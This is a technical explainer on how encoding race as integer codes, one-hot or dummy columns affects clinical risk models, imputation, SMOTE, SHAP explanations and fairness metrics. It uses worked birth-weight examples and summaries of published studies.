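Unlike decision trees, neural networks multiply the code by weights, so the spacing of the codes matters as well as their order. A simple network has a layer of hidden units. Each unit adds up the weighted inputs and applies a function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. If every input except race stays fixed, the log-odds from such a network form a line of straight segments, with at most one bend for each hidden unit. To fit the invented death rates, the line must go up from Asian to Black, down to Hispanic, up to Other and down to White, which takes three bends.

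When race is coded as a single number, a large network with enough data can learn a curve that bends sharply between neighbouring codes. A small network may not, because it has to use the same units for age, blood pressure and everything else. Sharp bends also need large weights, which regularisation penalises. The curve then comes out flatter than it should, and the estimate for Black patients moves towards those for Asian and Hispanic patients, whose codes are next to theirs. With one-hot encoding, each group has its own weight into every unit, so no group lies between two others.

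Nearest-neighbour methods share predictions between adjacent codes more directly. They estimate a patient's risk from the outcomes of the most similar patients in the training data, often measuring similarity by the sum of squared differences between inputs. If age is measured in decades, a Black patient (code 1) is at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from a Hispanic patient (code 2) who is ten years older, and 3² = 9 from a White patient (code 4) of the same age as the Black patient. The Hispanic patient is therefore closer. With one-hot encoding, any two different groups are a squared distance of 2 apart, so the totals become 3 and 2 and the White patient is closer.

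*Encoding Matters* (Kopp, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) tested how encoding changes what a small neural network learns. The network had five hidden units and a weight penalty. The researchers trained it on only 50 examples of each outcome to make it hard for the network to generalise. They used three synthetic datasets and five real ones, on income, bank marketing, cardiovascular disease, criminal sentencing in Cook County and mushrooms.

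They also introduced a measure of how heavily a model relies on a variable, called CaVaR, for categorical variable reliance. To calculate it, they shuffled the variable's values and recorded how far the predictions moved:

CaVaR = average of |predicted probability before shuffling − predicted probability after shuffling|

The average covers many shuffles and every possible combination of categories, such as Black patients with a graduate degree. Each combination counts equally, however rare. A CaVaR of 0.10 for race would mean that shuffling race changes the predicted probability by ten percentage points on average. Because the calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, it works even for combinations with hardly any data, but it can't be used to judge whether the model's reliance on race is justified.

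Kopp and colleagues then changed the encoding of only some variables and recorded how the networks' reliance on the variables changed. It changed significantly in all eight datasets, and more strongly in the synthetic ones. Networks generally relied most on variables with one-hot encoding. A developer who label-encodes race and one-hot encodes everything else may therefore unintentionally get a network that makes less use of race.

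Arbitrarily ordered integers generally had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each outcome), and one-hot encoding had the highest. Target encoding did best on the cardiovascular data, where the variables were continuous measurements cut into ranges and so had an order that one-hot encoding discarded. On the mushroom data, target encoding did no better than arbitrary integers because it gave categories with the same average outcome the same number, so the network could not distinguish them. Numbering the categories in order of their average outcome avoided these ties and did about as well as one-hot encoding.

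Kopp and colleagues recommend using the same encoding for all categorical variables, ordered or not. This is hard to follow in a clinical model. Their experiments assumed that every input was categorical, but most clinical models also have numeric inputs such as age and blood pressure. One-hot encoding cancer stage to match race would also discard a real order, which their cardiovascular result shows can reduce accuracy. Their ranking of the encodings is more useful here than their advice, but they used only 100 training examples, so the differences are probably larger than a hospital with thousands of records would see.

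### How current software treats a race column

Some software can avoid the false order, but usually only if the user declares which columns are categorical. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the library's trees do not currently support categorical variables, so they always split a column of race codes at thresholds.

XGBoost and LightGBM can handle categories directly. By default, however, both treat every column as continuous, according to JPMML's *LightGBM*, a guide to preparing data for these libraries. XGBoost's *Categorical Data* gives the test for a numeric column as "value < threshold". For a column declared as categorical, XGBoost tests whether the patient belongs to either a single category or a set of categories. It finds the set by sorting the categories, as in Fisher's result. Testing for a single category isolates any racial group in one step, whatever its code.

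Integer codes are therefore harmless in these libraries if the user declares the column as categorical. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* says that LightGBM offers "good accuracy with integer-encoded categorical features", but this applies to declared columns, for which LightGBM uses the integers only as names. It does not support label encoding in general. The same page suggests treating codes as ordinary numbers when a variable has very many categories, but recorded race rarely has that many.

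Declaring the race column as categorical doesn't guarantee a small group its own estimate. By default, LightGBM tests one category against the rest only if the variable has four or fewer categories, and the hospital's race column has five. It also requires at least 100 patients per categorical group and applies extra smoothing that mainly affects categories with few patients. These defaults protect against noise, but they can prevent the model from estimating risk separately for Black patients if the training data include only 60 of them.

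CatBoost takes a different approach. According to CatBoost's *Categorical features*, users should not one-hot encode their data beforehand, because it affects both training speed and quality. In ordinary classification, CatBoost itself uses one-hot encoding by default only for variables with at most two values. It turns a declared race column with more categories into outcome rates, a form of target encoding. As CatBoost's *Transforming categorical features to numerical features* explains, the software shuffles the patients and calculates each patient's value from those who come earlier:

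(earlier patients in the group with the outcome + prior) / (earlier patients in the group + 1)

The prior is a constant that depends on the settings. If it is 0.05 and only three Black patients came before, one of whom died, the next Black patient gets the value (1 + 0.05)/(3 + 1), or about 0.26.

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of neural network, trained in advance on a large collection of datasets, that can make predictions for a new table without further training. The first version of one such model, TabPFN, was generally weaker on categorical inputs, according to *Tokenize Features, Enhancing Tables* (2024). In the current documentation from the company Prior Labs, *Feature Engineering* tells users of TabPFN-3 to supply categories as they are, without integer or one-hot encoding them first. Because a column of integers looks like a quantity, *Improving performance* advises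 users to declare categorical columns, "especially integer-coded ones". A hospital file that stores race as words can therefore go in unchanged, but if it uses the NHANES codes from 1 to 7, users need to declare the race column as categorical.

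## Race codes in data preparation, transfer between hospitals and explanations

Declaring a race column as categorical keeps the model from treating the codes as numbers, but other steps still do arithmetic on them, both before the data reach the model and after it makes a prediction.

### Missing race and codes for "unknown"

A common way to fill missing values in a numeric column is to insert the column's average. This is often reasonable for blood pressure, but an average of race codes has no meaning. In the data on 189 births, where White = 1, Black = 2 and Other = 3, the average code is 1.85, which matches none of the categories.

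The damage from filling in a missing race with the average code, 1.85, depends on the model. For a new mother whose race is missing, the logistic model with a single race code predicts a 31% risk of low birth weight, which is about the overall rate. A decision tree with cuts at 1.5 and 2.5 puts her among the Black mothers and predicts 42%. However the groups are numbered, the average falls in the range of the middle code, so the tree gives her the risk of whichever group has that code.

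| Numbering | Average code | Group the tree puts her in | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 1, Black 2, Other 3 | 1.85 | Black | 42% |
| Black 0, Other 1, White 2 | 1.37 | Other | 37% |
| Black 0, Caucasian 1, Other 2 | 1.22 | White | 24% |

Inserting the most common category instead gives her a race that exists, but it counts every mother with a missing value as White.

Many data files record unknown values with a code such as 9 or 99 instead of leaving them blank. The logistic model fitted to the original codes gives a mother coded 9 a risk of 81% and a mother coded 99 a risk of almost 100%. Such codes in the training data also distort the estimates for everyone else. Adding five mothers coded 99, two of them with low-weight babies, would cut the coefficient from 0.32 to about 0.005. The model would then predict a risk of about 31% for White, Black and other mothers alike.

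In version 1.8 of scikit-learn, OrdinalEncoder leaves missing values missing unless the user chooses a number for them, which is hard to do well. In a 2024 discussion on GitHub, a developer of the library acknowledged that an example in its documentation suggested −1, and supported an option to use the next free number instead. With the hospital codes, −1 puts patients of unknown race next to Asian patients (0), and the next free number, 5, puts them next to White patients (4).

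In *Predicting Survival of Patients With Rectal Neuroendocrine Tumors Using Machine Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021) filled in missing values with the average of the five most similar patients. Race was missing for 428 of their 10,580 patients from a US cancer registry. Suppose race is coded as Black = 0, Other = 1 and White = 2, and three of a patient's five neighbours are White and two are Black. The average is 1.2, which is closest to "Other", although none of the five is in that group. One-hot columns would give 0.6 for White and 0.4 for Black, which matches the neighbours' proportions. The paper reports label encoding for text and one-hot encoding for unordered variables with three or more categories, so it is unclear which result the method produced for race.

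Filling in missing race values also discards the fact that they were missing. Only 5 of the 428 patients with missing race (1.2%) died within five years, compared with 13.7% of the others. This may be because death certificates record race, so a registry could fill in the value for patients who die. If so, a separate "unknown" category would improve the model's predictions on these data by revealing who survived. It would not help in the same way with new patients, whose survival over the next five years cannot yet have affected whether their race is recorded.

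If there is no such leak, a separate category for missing race is the simplest solution. *Machine Learning for Dynamic and Short-Term Prediction of Preeclampsia* describes a model that uses one-hot encoding for race and fills gaps with the median only in continuous variables. However, it merges "other" and "unknown" into one category, so patients with no recorded race share an estimate with patients from several small groups.

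### Artificial patients between two groups

Deaths are usually rare in clinical data, and some developers balance the training set with SMOTE, which Chuang and colleagues also used on their dialysis data. The method, from the paper by Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), *SMOTE*, picks a real patient with the rarer outcome and one of that patient's nearest neighbours with the same outcome, then places a new patient with that outcome at a random point between them:

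new value = *x* + *u* × (*x*′ − *x*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are the two patients' values for an input, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. With *u* = 0.5, an Asian patient aged 60 (code 0) and a Hispanic patient aged 70 (code 2) produce an artificial patient aged 65 with race code 1, which means Black. Most artificial patients get a fractional race code, but a tree with cuts halfway between the codes would still group half of those generated between these two patients as Black. Between an Asian and a White patient, it would group three quarters as Black, Hispanic or other. Rounding the codes to whole numbers only hides the problem, because the invented races then look valid.

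These artificial patients all died, so they raise the apparent death rate of the groups in the middle of the numbering. With one-hot encoding, the point halfway between the same two patients is 0.5 Asian and 0.5 Hispanic. That isn't a real patient either, but it doesn't add a death to a third group.

Chawla and colleagues proposed a variant for data that mix continuous and nominal inputs, SMOTE-NC. It works in three steps:

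1. Calculate the standard deviation of each continuous input among patients with the rarer outcome, and take the median of these values.
2. Find each patient's nearest neighbours, adding the square of that median to the squared distance for every nominal input on which two patients differ.
3. Interpolate the continuous inputs as before, but give each nominal input the value that most of the nearest neighbours have.

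If the median is 15, two patients who differ by 8 years of age and 6 points of blood pressure are √(8² + 6²) = 10 apart when they have the same recorded race, and √(8² + 6² + 15²) ≈ 18 apart when they don't. The calculation doesn't use the code numbers, so their false order doesn't affect the distance.

The vote in the third step can leave small groups underrepresented among the artificial patients. In a dataset of 900 White and 100 Black patients with a 10% death rate in each group, balancing the outcomes requires 800 artificial deaths. If race had no influence on who the neighbours are, at least three of five neighbours would be Black less than 1% of the time, so only about 7 of the 800 artificial patients would be Black. The death rate in the balanced data would then be 52% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, although the real rates were equal. The distance penalty reduces this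 gap by favouring neighbours of the same race, but the size of the reduction depends on the data. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of such methods, also describes taking the category from the closer of the two patients being combined, which should keep the groups' shares nearer to the real ones.

SMOTE-NC creates no artificial deaths for a racial group in which nobody died. *Predicting Symptoms of Amotivation and Anhedonia among University Students* (2026) gives a similar example with treatment codes. If the patients with diabetes have only treatments 1 and 3, SMOTE-NC can never create a diabetes patient with treatment 2. The paper instead predicts the category with a model trained on the full range of codes, and presents the extra variety as an advantage. That advantage is doubtful for race, since the method could invent deaths in a group that had none.

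When Chawla and colleagues introduced SMOTE-NC, they tested it on only one dataset, where it had a lower AUC than removing some cases from the more common class. Ordinary SMOTE on the continuous inputs alone did no better, so SMOTE-NC's handling of nominal inputs probably did not cause the lower AUC.

Papers on clinical models may not report which variant of SMOTE was used. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning–Based Model for Predicting All-Cause Mortality*, Ding, Fang and Fang (2026) used NHANES survey data for patients with diabetes and hypertension, and applied SMOTE only to the training data. Race was one of the model's inputs, but they report neither the SMOTE variant nor how they coded race.

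### Codes that change between hospitals

An encoder that assigns codes in alphabetical order includes only the categories in the data it is fitted to. In the LabelEncoder example in the scikit-learn documentation, the values 1, 2 and 6 become 0, 1 and 2. If a second hospital fits a new encoder to its own records and has no patients from one group, the code for every later group drops by one and matches a different group's code at the first hospital.

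Suppose a logistic model trained on the birth data uses Black = 0, Other = 1 and White = 2. At a hospital with no Black mothers, a newly fitted encoder assigns Other = 0 and White = 1. The model then predicts 46% for other mothers instead of 35%, and 35% for White mothers instead of 25%. Every code has fallen by one, so every mother's log-odds rise by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The AUC would therefore not change, even though many more mothers would cross a 40% threshold.

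The problem is worst when software encodes one patient at a time, because each patient's race is then the only category in the file and every patient gets the first code, whatever their race.

Saving the original encoder and applying it unchanged at the new hospital keeps the race codes consistent. By default, scikit-learn's OrdinalEncoder raises an error if the new data contain a category that was absent from the training data. Cheng and colleagues used the registry's encoding when they tested their model on 68 patients at a hospital in Beijing. If they had label-encoded race and fitted a new encoder there, the patients, presumably almost all in the "Others" category, would have received code 0, the code that alphabetical encoding of the registry gives to Black patients. Compared with White patients in the registry, Black patients had a 45% higher hazard of death and the "Others" group a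 17% lower one.

Some software assigns numbers to categories automatically. *Out of (the) bag* (Smith, Biggs and colleagues, 2024) compares how four random forest packages treat categories. Three are for the language R, which can store categories either as plain text or as a "factor", a column with a fixed list of permitted values. The table gives the findings as of 2024, and later versions of the packages may differ.

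| Package | Race stored as text | Race stored as an unordered factor | Category absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ranger | Converts it to an unordered factor | Tries every division, orders alphabetically or orders by outcome, depending on a setting | Sends all such patients down the same branch at a given split |
| randomForest | Orders it alphabetically | Tries every division or orders by outcome | Fails with a factor; with text, the codes may not match |
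| randomForestSRC | Cannot process it | Tries some of the divisions | Treats it as missing |
| scikit-learn | One-hot encoding | One-hot encoding | Treats it as missing |

Users must carry out the step in the scikit-learn row themselves. Among the R packages, randomForest has the riskiest treatment of text. Smith and colleagues warn that its codes will not match those used in training if the new data lack some of the training categories or include others. A package that refuses to process text is less convenient but safer, because the user finds out about the problem before any patient gets a prediction. Smith and colleagues also found that ordering categories by outcome can bias a forest's internal error estimate, which is a problem for target encoding more generally.

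### Explanations of a race code

Developers often explain a model with SHAP values, which split the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. In principle, the calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

The usual SHAP summary plot has a row for each input, with a dot for each patient. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour runs from blue for a low input value to red for a high one. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* explains the colours this way to readers new to SHAP. The colours work well for age or for a yes-or-no input such as palliative care, but not for race, because races have no order from low to high.

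In the birth data example, race is the only input to the tree with two cuts, so each SHAP value is the group's observed rate minus the overall rate of 31%. The last three columns give the colour of each group's dots.

| Mother's race | SHAP value (percentage points) | White 1, Black 2, Other 3 | Black 0, Other 1, White 2 | Black 0, Caucasian 1, Other 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −7 | Blue | Red | Purple |
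| Black | +11 | Purple | Blue | Blue |
| Other | +6 | Red | Purple | Red |

The predictions are identical under both numberings, but a "low" race appears to protect mothers under the first and a "high" race appears to protect them under the second.

Cheng and colleagues published a summary plot of 12 inputs, including race. They explain that red means a large value, blue a small one and purple a value close to the overall average. Using age as their example, they correctly read the plot as showing that older patients were less likely to survive five years. But readers cannot tell from this key which racial group a red dot represents, and a race "close to the overall average" has no meaning. If race entered the model as a single code, purple would mark groups with codes near the average.

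A ranking of inputs by average SHAP value does not show which patients an input affected or in which direction. Ding and colleagues found that race was the second most influential input in their model, after age, but only their separate plots by group show that non-Hispanic White patients had higher SHAP values, meaning higher predicted mortality. They caution that this probably reflects social conditions and access to care more than biology.

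The easiest fix for a label-encoded race column is to plot its SHAP values by group. The horizontal positions of the dots still correctly describe what the model does, so the developer only has to replace the colour scale with group names. *Explainable machine learning for health disparities*, a study of type 2 diabetes, averaged SHAP values separately for Black, Hispanic and White participants, which lets readers compare the groups however race is coded.

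One-hot encoding gives each group its own row in a SHAP chart, and people usually add the rows to get a total for race. *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* tells readers to do this with its bar charts. In a logistic model without interactions, the sum is correct on the log-odds scale if the SHAP calculation averages over each column separately. With White mothers as the reference group in the birth data, a Black mother gets +0.73 from the column for Black mothers and −0.23 from the column for the "other" race group, because she is not in it. Neither column alone gives the effect of race, but the total, 0.50, is exactly how far her log-odds are above the average.

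For more complex models, the sum is generally wrong. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, showed that splitting one input into several columns changes the calculation for every input, including non-categorical ones. In their simulation with one three-category input and three continuous inputs, the sum often had the opposite sign to the correct value. With such an error, a patient's race could appear to have lowered the prediction when it had raised it.

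Their solution is to treat all the race columns as a single input, revealing them together at every step. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls adding the columns "a common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, a version of the same calculation for grouped inputs.

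## How a coding error becomes unequal treatment

A wrong risk estimate changes a patient's care only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of a decision threshold. The harm from a bad race code therefore depends on how many patients in each group it moves across the threshold.

### Four measures and their conflict

Three of the usual measures are simple fractions, calculated separately for each group:

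- selection rate = flagged patients / all patients
- true-positive rate = flagged patients with the outcome / all patients with the outcome
- false-positive rate = flagged patients without the outcome / all patients without the outcome.

The fourth, calibration within groups, concerns the risk estimates themselves. For every predicted risk *p* and every group *g*, it requires:

P(outcome | predicted risk = *p*, group = *g*) = *p*

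If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 Black patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome, and the same should hold for 100 White patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* compares Black and White patients on all four measures. It treats a lower true-positive rate in one group as a fairness concern because the model misses a larger share of that group's real cases.

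When groups have different outcome rates, a model generally can't satisfy all four kinds of equality. If *r* is a group's outcome rate, then:

selection rate = *r* × true-positive rate + (1 − *r*) × false-positive rate

If a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in two groups, but 10% of one group and 20% of the other have the outcome, it selects 26% of the first group and 32% of the second. Making these selection rates equal would mean changing a true-positive or false-positive rate. Calibration adds to the conflict because a calibrated model gives higher risks, on average, to the group with the higher outcome rate. More of that group's patients are usually above the threshold, whether or not they go on to have the outcome, so its true-positive and false-positive rates both tend to be higher.

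Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, consider an extreme case in which group membership is the only input and the model knows each group's risk exactly. If two groups' risks are on opposite sides of the threshold, the true-positive rate is 100% in one group and 0% in the other. They call this gap irreducible because more data would not shrink it. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing between fairness measures as a policy decision, since the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

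### The birth-weight models at a 35% threshold

Suppose a clinic offers extra monitoring to every mother whose estimated risk of a low-weight baby is at least 35%. The models fitted to the 189 births use race alone, so all mothers in a racial group have the same estimate, and the clinic flags either the whole group or none of it. The table shows the results of applying this threshold to the four logistic models, using the University of Toronto counts of 59 low-weight births and 130 others.

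| Encoding | Groups flagged | Low-weight births caught | False alarms | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy encoding | Black, Other | 36 | 57 | 58% | 0.59 |
| White 1, Black 2, Other 3 | Other | 25 | 42 | 60% | 0.58 |
| Black 0, Other 1, White 2 | Black | 11 | 15 | 67% | 0.59 |
| Black 0, Caucasian 1, Other 2 | None | 0 | 0 | 69% | 0.52 |

With the original codes, the clinic misses all 11 low-weight births to Black mothers, the group with the highest rate. With the alphabetical codes, it catches those 11 but misses all 25 in the "other" group. Dummy encoding flags both groups but still misses all 23 low-weight births to White mothers, which is the irreducible gap that Mougan and colleagues describe. No encoding of race could close this gap unless the clinic flagged every mother or none.

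With the "Caucasian" numbering, the model selects no one. Its selection rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate are therefore zero in every group, so it would pass three tests of equality without helping anyone. Checking calibration within groups reveals the problem, because the model predicts about a 30% risk of a low-weight baby for Black mothers, but 42% of them had one.

These results exaggerate what would happen in practice. The alphabetical model's estimate for the "other" group is 34.6%, so a threshold of 34% would flag the group after all. At 30%, the original and alphabetical codes flag the same two groups as dummy encoding. The "Caucasian" numbering does worse at that threshold. It flags White mothers and the "other" group but not Black mothers, whose estimate is 29.5%.

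A model with more inputs would also give mothers in the same group different risks, so the coding error would change the monitoring decision only for those near the threshold. The original codes put Black mothers' log-odds 0.45 too low. If a fuller model made an error of the same size, it would wrongly deny monitoring to Black mothers whose correct risk was between 35% and 46%. A Black mother with a correct risk of 60% would get an estimate of 49% and still be monitored. The alphabetical error for the "other" group is only 0.12, which would deny monitoring to mothers with correct risks between 35% and 38% in a fuller model but denies it to the whole group in the race-only model.

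### Why overall performance hides the error

Accuracy ranks the four models almost exactly backwards. The model that flags nobody scores highest and dummy encoding scores lowest. Fewer than half the mothers in every group had a low-weight baby, so flagging any group adds more false alarms than correct warnings and so lowers accuracy. A clinic that chooses a 35% threshold considers a missed case worse than a false alarm, but accuracy counts them equally.

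The alphabetical codes put the three groups in the same order as dummy encoding does, so the two models have exactly the same AUC even though one misses 25 more low-weight births than the other at the threshold. The original codes lower the AUC by only 0.01.

The quantity that training maximises is no better at revealing the problem. The average log-likelihood per birth is −0.608 with dummy encoding and −0.611 with the original codes. Black mothers make up 14% of the data, and the effect is weaker still for smaller groups. If a group with share *w* has a true risk of *r* and the model predicts *q* for everyone in it, the average log-likelihood falls by:

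*w* × [*r* × ln(*r*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*))]

If a model predicts a 15% risk for a group whose true risk is 20%, and the group makes up 3% of patients, the error raises the average log loss across all patients by about 0.0003. A developer comparing two versions of a model would probably dismiss a difference that small as noise. The AUC is similarly insensitive, because if the group makes up 3% of the patients with the outcome and 3% of those without, 94% of the pairs that the AUC compares include nobody from the group.

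Overall metrics can also hide unequal effects in real patient data. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares emergency department models with and without race as an input. Overall accuracy was 76.75% for both, and the AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. But when race was included, the true-positive rate fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. The change came from adding race, not from recoding it.

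### When the harm is large and when it is negligible

The error is largest when a group in the middle of the numbering has the highest or lowest risk. It affects care most when the model has few other inputs and many of the group's patients have risks near the threshold. A bedside score that uses race and four yes-or-no questions is more vulnerable than a model with fifty laboratory values.

The numbering hardly matters if the other inputs already account for the differences in risk between groups. The correct coefficients for race are then all close to zero, so a single coefficient of zero on the race code approximates them well. A flexible model with plenty of data can also learn each group's risk however the groups are numbered.

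The closest clinical evidence comes from *Beyond Binary Classification*, in which Mujahid and Penkova (2026) used NHANES data on 15,356 adults to predict whether each had normal blood sugar, prediabetes or diabetes. They label-encoded the categorical inputs, including race, which they took from the older NHANES column with five codes. They then repeated the main XGBoost model with one-hot and target encoding. Accuracy was 71% with label and one-hot encoding and 72% with target encoding, and the scores for detecting prediabetes were just as close.

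The encoding was unlikely to make much difference here. XGBoost could use at least 400 trees, each with a maximum depth of three to five cuts, which is ample for separating five codes, and fasting glucose was by far the strongest predictor. Mujahid and Penkova also trained a logistic regression, where the race code should matter more, but they didn't vary its encoding. They also didn't compare the encodings within each racial group, so the near-identical overall results could hide a change for one group. They did report each group's true-positive rate for prediabetes, with and without weighting patients by race. Weighting raised the rate for some groups and lowered it for others, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates stayed similar.

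Searches of the medical and machine learning literature found no clinical study that changes only the encoding of race and compares the errors for each racial group, so the size of the effect on real patients is unknown. One reason may be that clinical papers rarely measure fairness. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness measure.

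Two studies outside medicine come closer to an answer, but neither is conclusive. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) examined 37 machine learning programs, most of them from the data science site Kaggle. Where a program used label encoding, they replaced it with one-hot encoding, left the other steps alone and identified the predictions that changed. For each group, they subtracted the number of changes against it from the number in its favour, then divided by the group's size. They treated a difference between the groups' results as bias from the encoder.

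They found such bias in data on German loan applicants and on passengers of the *Titanic*. In the *Titanic* example they discuss, the encoded column was based on surnames, with 667 different values among 891 passengers, and they compared men with women. This example differs greatly from a race column with five categories. They also used one-hot encoding as the neutral reference, and so attributed any difference to the label encoder.

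Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019) compared integer and one-hot encoding in decision trees and random forests in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*. They measured fairness by sex in US income data and by age in the German loan data. Most differences on the income data were negligible. However, they had dropped people with missing values only from the integer version, so the two versions did not contain the same people. For the loan data, the paper favours one-hot encoding in its results section but integers in its discussion. They also chose tree software that supports categorical inputs, so the trees may have used the integers only as category names. If so, the experiment did not test the false order that label encoding imposes.

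### Other causes of unequal predictions

A gap between racial groups can have causes other than an encoding error, as in the dummy-encoded birth-weight model. The most direct way to check for an encoding error is to fit the same model to the same data with dummy encoding. If the gap persists, it has another cause, though chance can make it grow or shrink when groups are small.

Real differences in risk, whether from poverty, access to care or something else, are one such cause. Another is the outcome label, because models learn from what hospitals recorded, which may differ from what happened to patients. Park, Singh and colleagues (2020) studied treatment for opioid use disorder and found that the choice of outcome label or fairness measure could reverse which race the bias favoured. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* identified recurrences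 from patterns of health care use, and acknowledges that mistakes in this step could affect the measured bias in an unknown direction.

Poor data on race can also produce a gap between groups. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes four models that predicted readmission after bowel cancer surgery from the records of 112,077 patients. A model counted as fair if the ratio of two groups' favourable prediction rates was between about 0.80 and 1.25. The models met this standard when Black patients were compared with White patients. They failed it only for the "Other" group, which made up less than 6% of patients and may have included people whose race staff had recorded wrongly. One-hot encoding would give this group its own column but would not correct any errors in the records.

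Fixing the encoding can even make predictions less fair. Suppose 20% of both Black and White patients have a disease, but doctors test Black patients less often and diagnose only 12% of them. Unpenalised logistic regression with dummy encoding matches the recorded rate, so its average estimate for Black patients is 12%. A label-encoded model might raise that average to 15% because the groups with neighbouring codes have higher recorded rates, which brings it closer to the true 20% by luck. If follow-up requires an estimate of at least 14%, a Black patient with the average estimate would receive it under label encoding but not under the correct encoding.

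Mougan and colleagues used data from COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. They trained models to predict whether COMPAS had rated a person as low risk or higher risk, not whether the person reoffended. Adding ethnicity, with either one-hot or target encoding, raised the AUC and widened the gaps between groups. The higher AUC meant that the models reproduced the COMPAS ratings more closely, including any bias in them. The study did not test label encoding.

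Mougan and colleagues distinguish irreducible gaps from reducible ones, which come from having too few patients in a group and shrink as data accumulate. The error from label encoding in a logistic model fits neither description, because removing it would take a different set of columns rather than more patients.

### From predictions to patient outcomes

Equal error rates may matter less than whether patients end up equally well off. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* using UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection in children under two with a fever. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. After the urine test, a second model recommends antibiotics if the risk is at least 5%.

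The 2018 version of the first model was a logistic regression with five yes-or-no inputs, including whether the child was Black. The 2022 version dropped race and added the duration of the fever and any earlier infection. Comparing the two versions shows how much the results of different fairness measures can differ for the same change. It does not test the effect of label encoding, because the change removed race rather than recoding it, and a two-category input has no false order.

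The gap in true-positive rates between Black and other children fell from 0.44 to 0.14, a statistically significant improvement, although both figures are very uncertain (standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.19). Anderson and colleagues then calculated the expected utility of the decisions:

expected utility = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | decision) × utility of the outcome

This was 0.950 for both versions. The difference between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Many catheter recommendations changed, however. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that more equal predictions did not lead to more equal outcomes, and that developers should assess both.

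The general point is sound, but the calculation is weak evidence that the children fared equally well. The utilities come from dollar costs, such as $900 for a basic emergency visit and about $24 for the catheter. A missed infection adds only the cost of another visit and a $4 antibiotic, with nothing for pain or lasting damage. Anderson and colleagues also set the utilities so that taking and not taking a sample were equally good at a risk of exactly 2%, so a child whose estimate moves slightly across that threshold can hardly affect the total.

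A further limitation, which matters most for encoding errors, is that the calculation uses the models' predicted probabilities rather than the children's actual outcomes. If a model estimates a child's risk at 2% when it is really 4%, the expected cost of leaving the infection untreated appears to be about $18 instead of $36, before the paper rescales costs. A race code that made a group's estimates too low would therefore make that group's expected outcomes look better than they were.

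Anderson and colleagues recognise that the method needs well-calibrated probabilities, and their results barely changed when they recalibrated the models. A label-encoded model needs a separate calibration check for each racial group, because errors in different groups can cancel out. The check also has to show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a 2026 review, notes that expected calibration error, a common summary, treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Two groups could have the same score even if one gets too many catheters and the other too few, so the review recommends a calibration plot for each group.

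## One-hot and dummy encoding

One-hot and dummy encoding give racial groups separate columns, which removes the false order and spacing that a single numeric code imposes. The two methods give the same predictions in a regression without a penalty, but different ones when a penalty is added. Both also need rules for patients who belong to several of the groups or to none.

### Why a regression leaves one column out

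For the 189 births, one-hot encoding produces three columns, for White, Black and other mothers. Each mother has a single 1, so the three columns add up to 1 in every row, duplicating the intercept's column of ones. Adding 10 to the intercept and subtracting 10 from all three race coefficients leaves every mother's predicted risk unchanged. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well, a problem called the dummy variable trap.

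Dummy encoding avoids the dummy variable trap by leaving out the column for one group, the reference group, which fixes that group's coefficient at zero. The intercept then equals the reference group's log-odds.

| Reference group | Intercept | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −1.15 | none | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Black | −0.31 | −0.84 | none | −0.21 |
| Other | −0.52 | −0.64 | 0.21 | none |

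All three rows give the same risks of 24%, 42% and 37%, but their coefficients compare different groups, so the p-values differ. With White mothers as the reference group, both coefficients have a p-value of 0.07. With the "other" group as the reference, the coefficient for Black mothers has a p-value of 0.66, because it measures the small gap between those two groups.

Some developers delete columns that are not statistically significant. In a dummy-encoded model, deleting a column merges that group with the reference group. Deleting the column for Black mothers lowers their estimate to 28% if White mothers are the reference group, but only to 39% if the "other" group is the reference.

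Decision trees have no intercept, so they gain nothing from dropping a column. When five groups are encoded in four columns, a tree needs four splits to isolate the reference group but only one to isolate any other group.

### What a penalty does to the columns

Regularisation makes the choice of reference group affect the predictions. Ridge regression, a common form, chooses the coefficients that minimise

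−log-likelihood + (λ/2) × (sum of squared coefficients)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum leaves out the intercept. The table shows the estimated risks for the birth data with λ = 5.

| Columns | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, any encoding | 24.0% | 42.3% | 37.3% |
| Dummy, reference White | 27.6% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Dummy, reference Black | 26.2% | 35.3% | 36.8% |
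| Dummy, reference Other | 26.2% | 39.2% | 35.3% |
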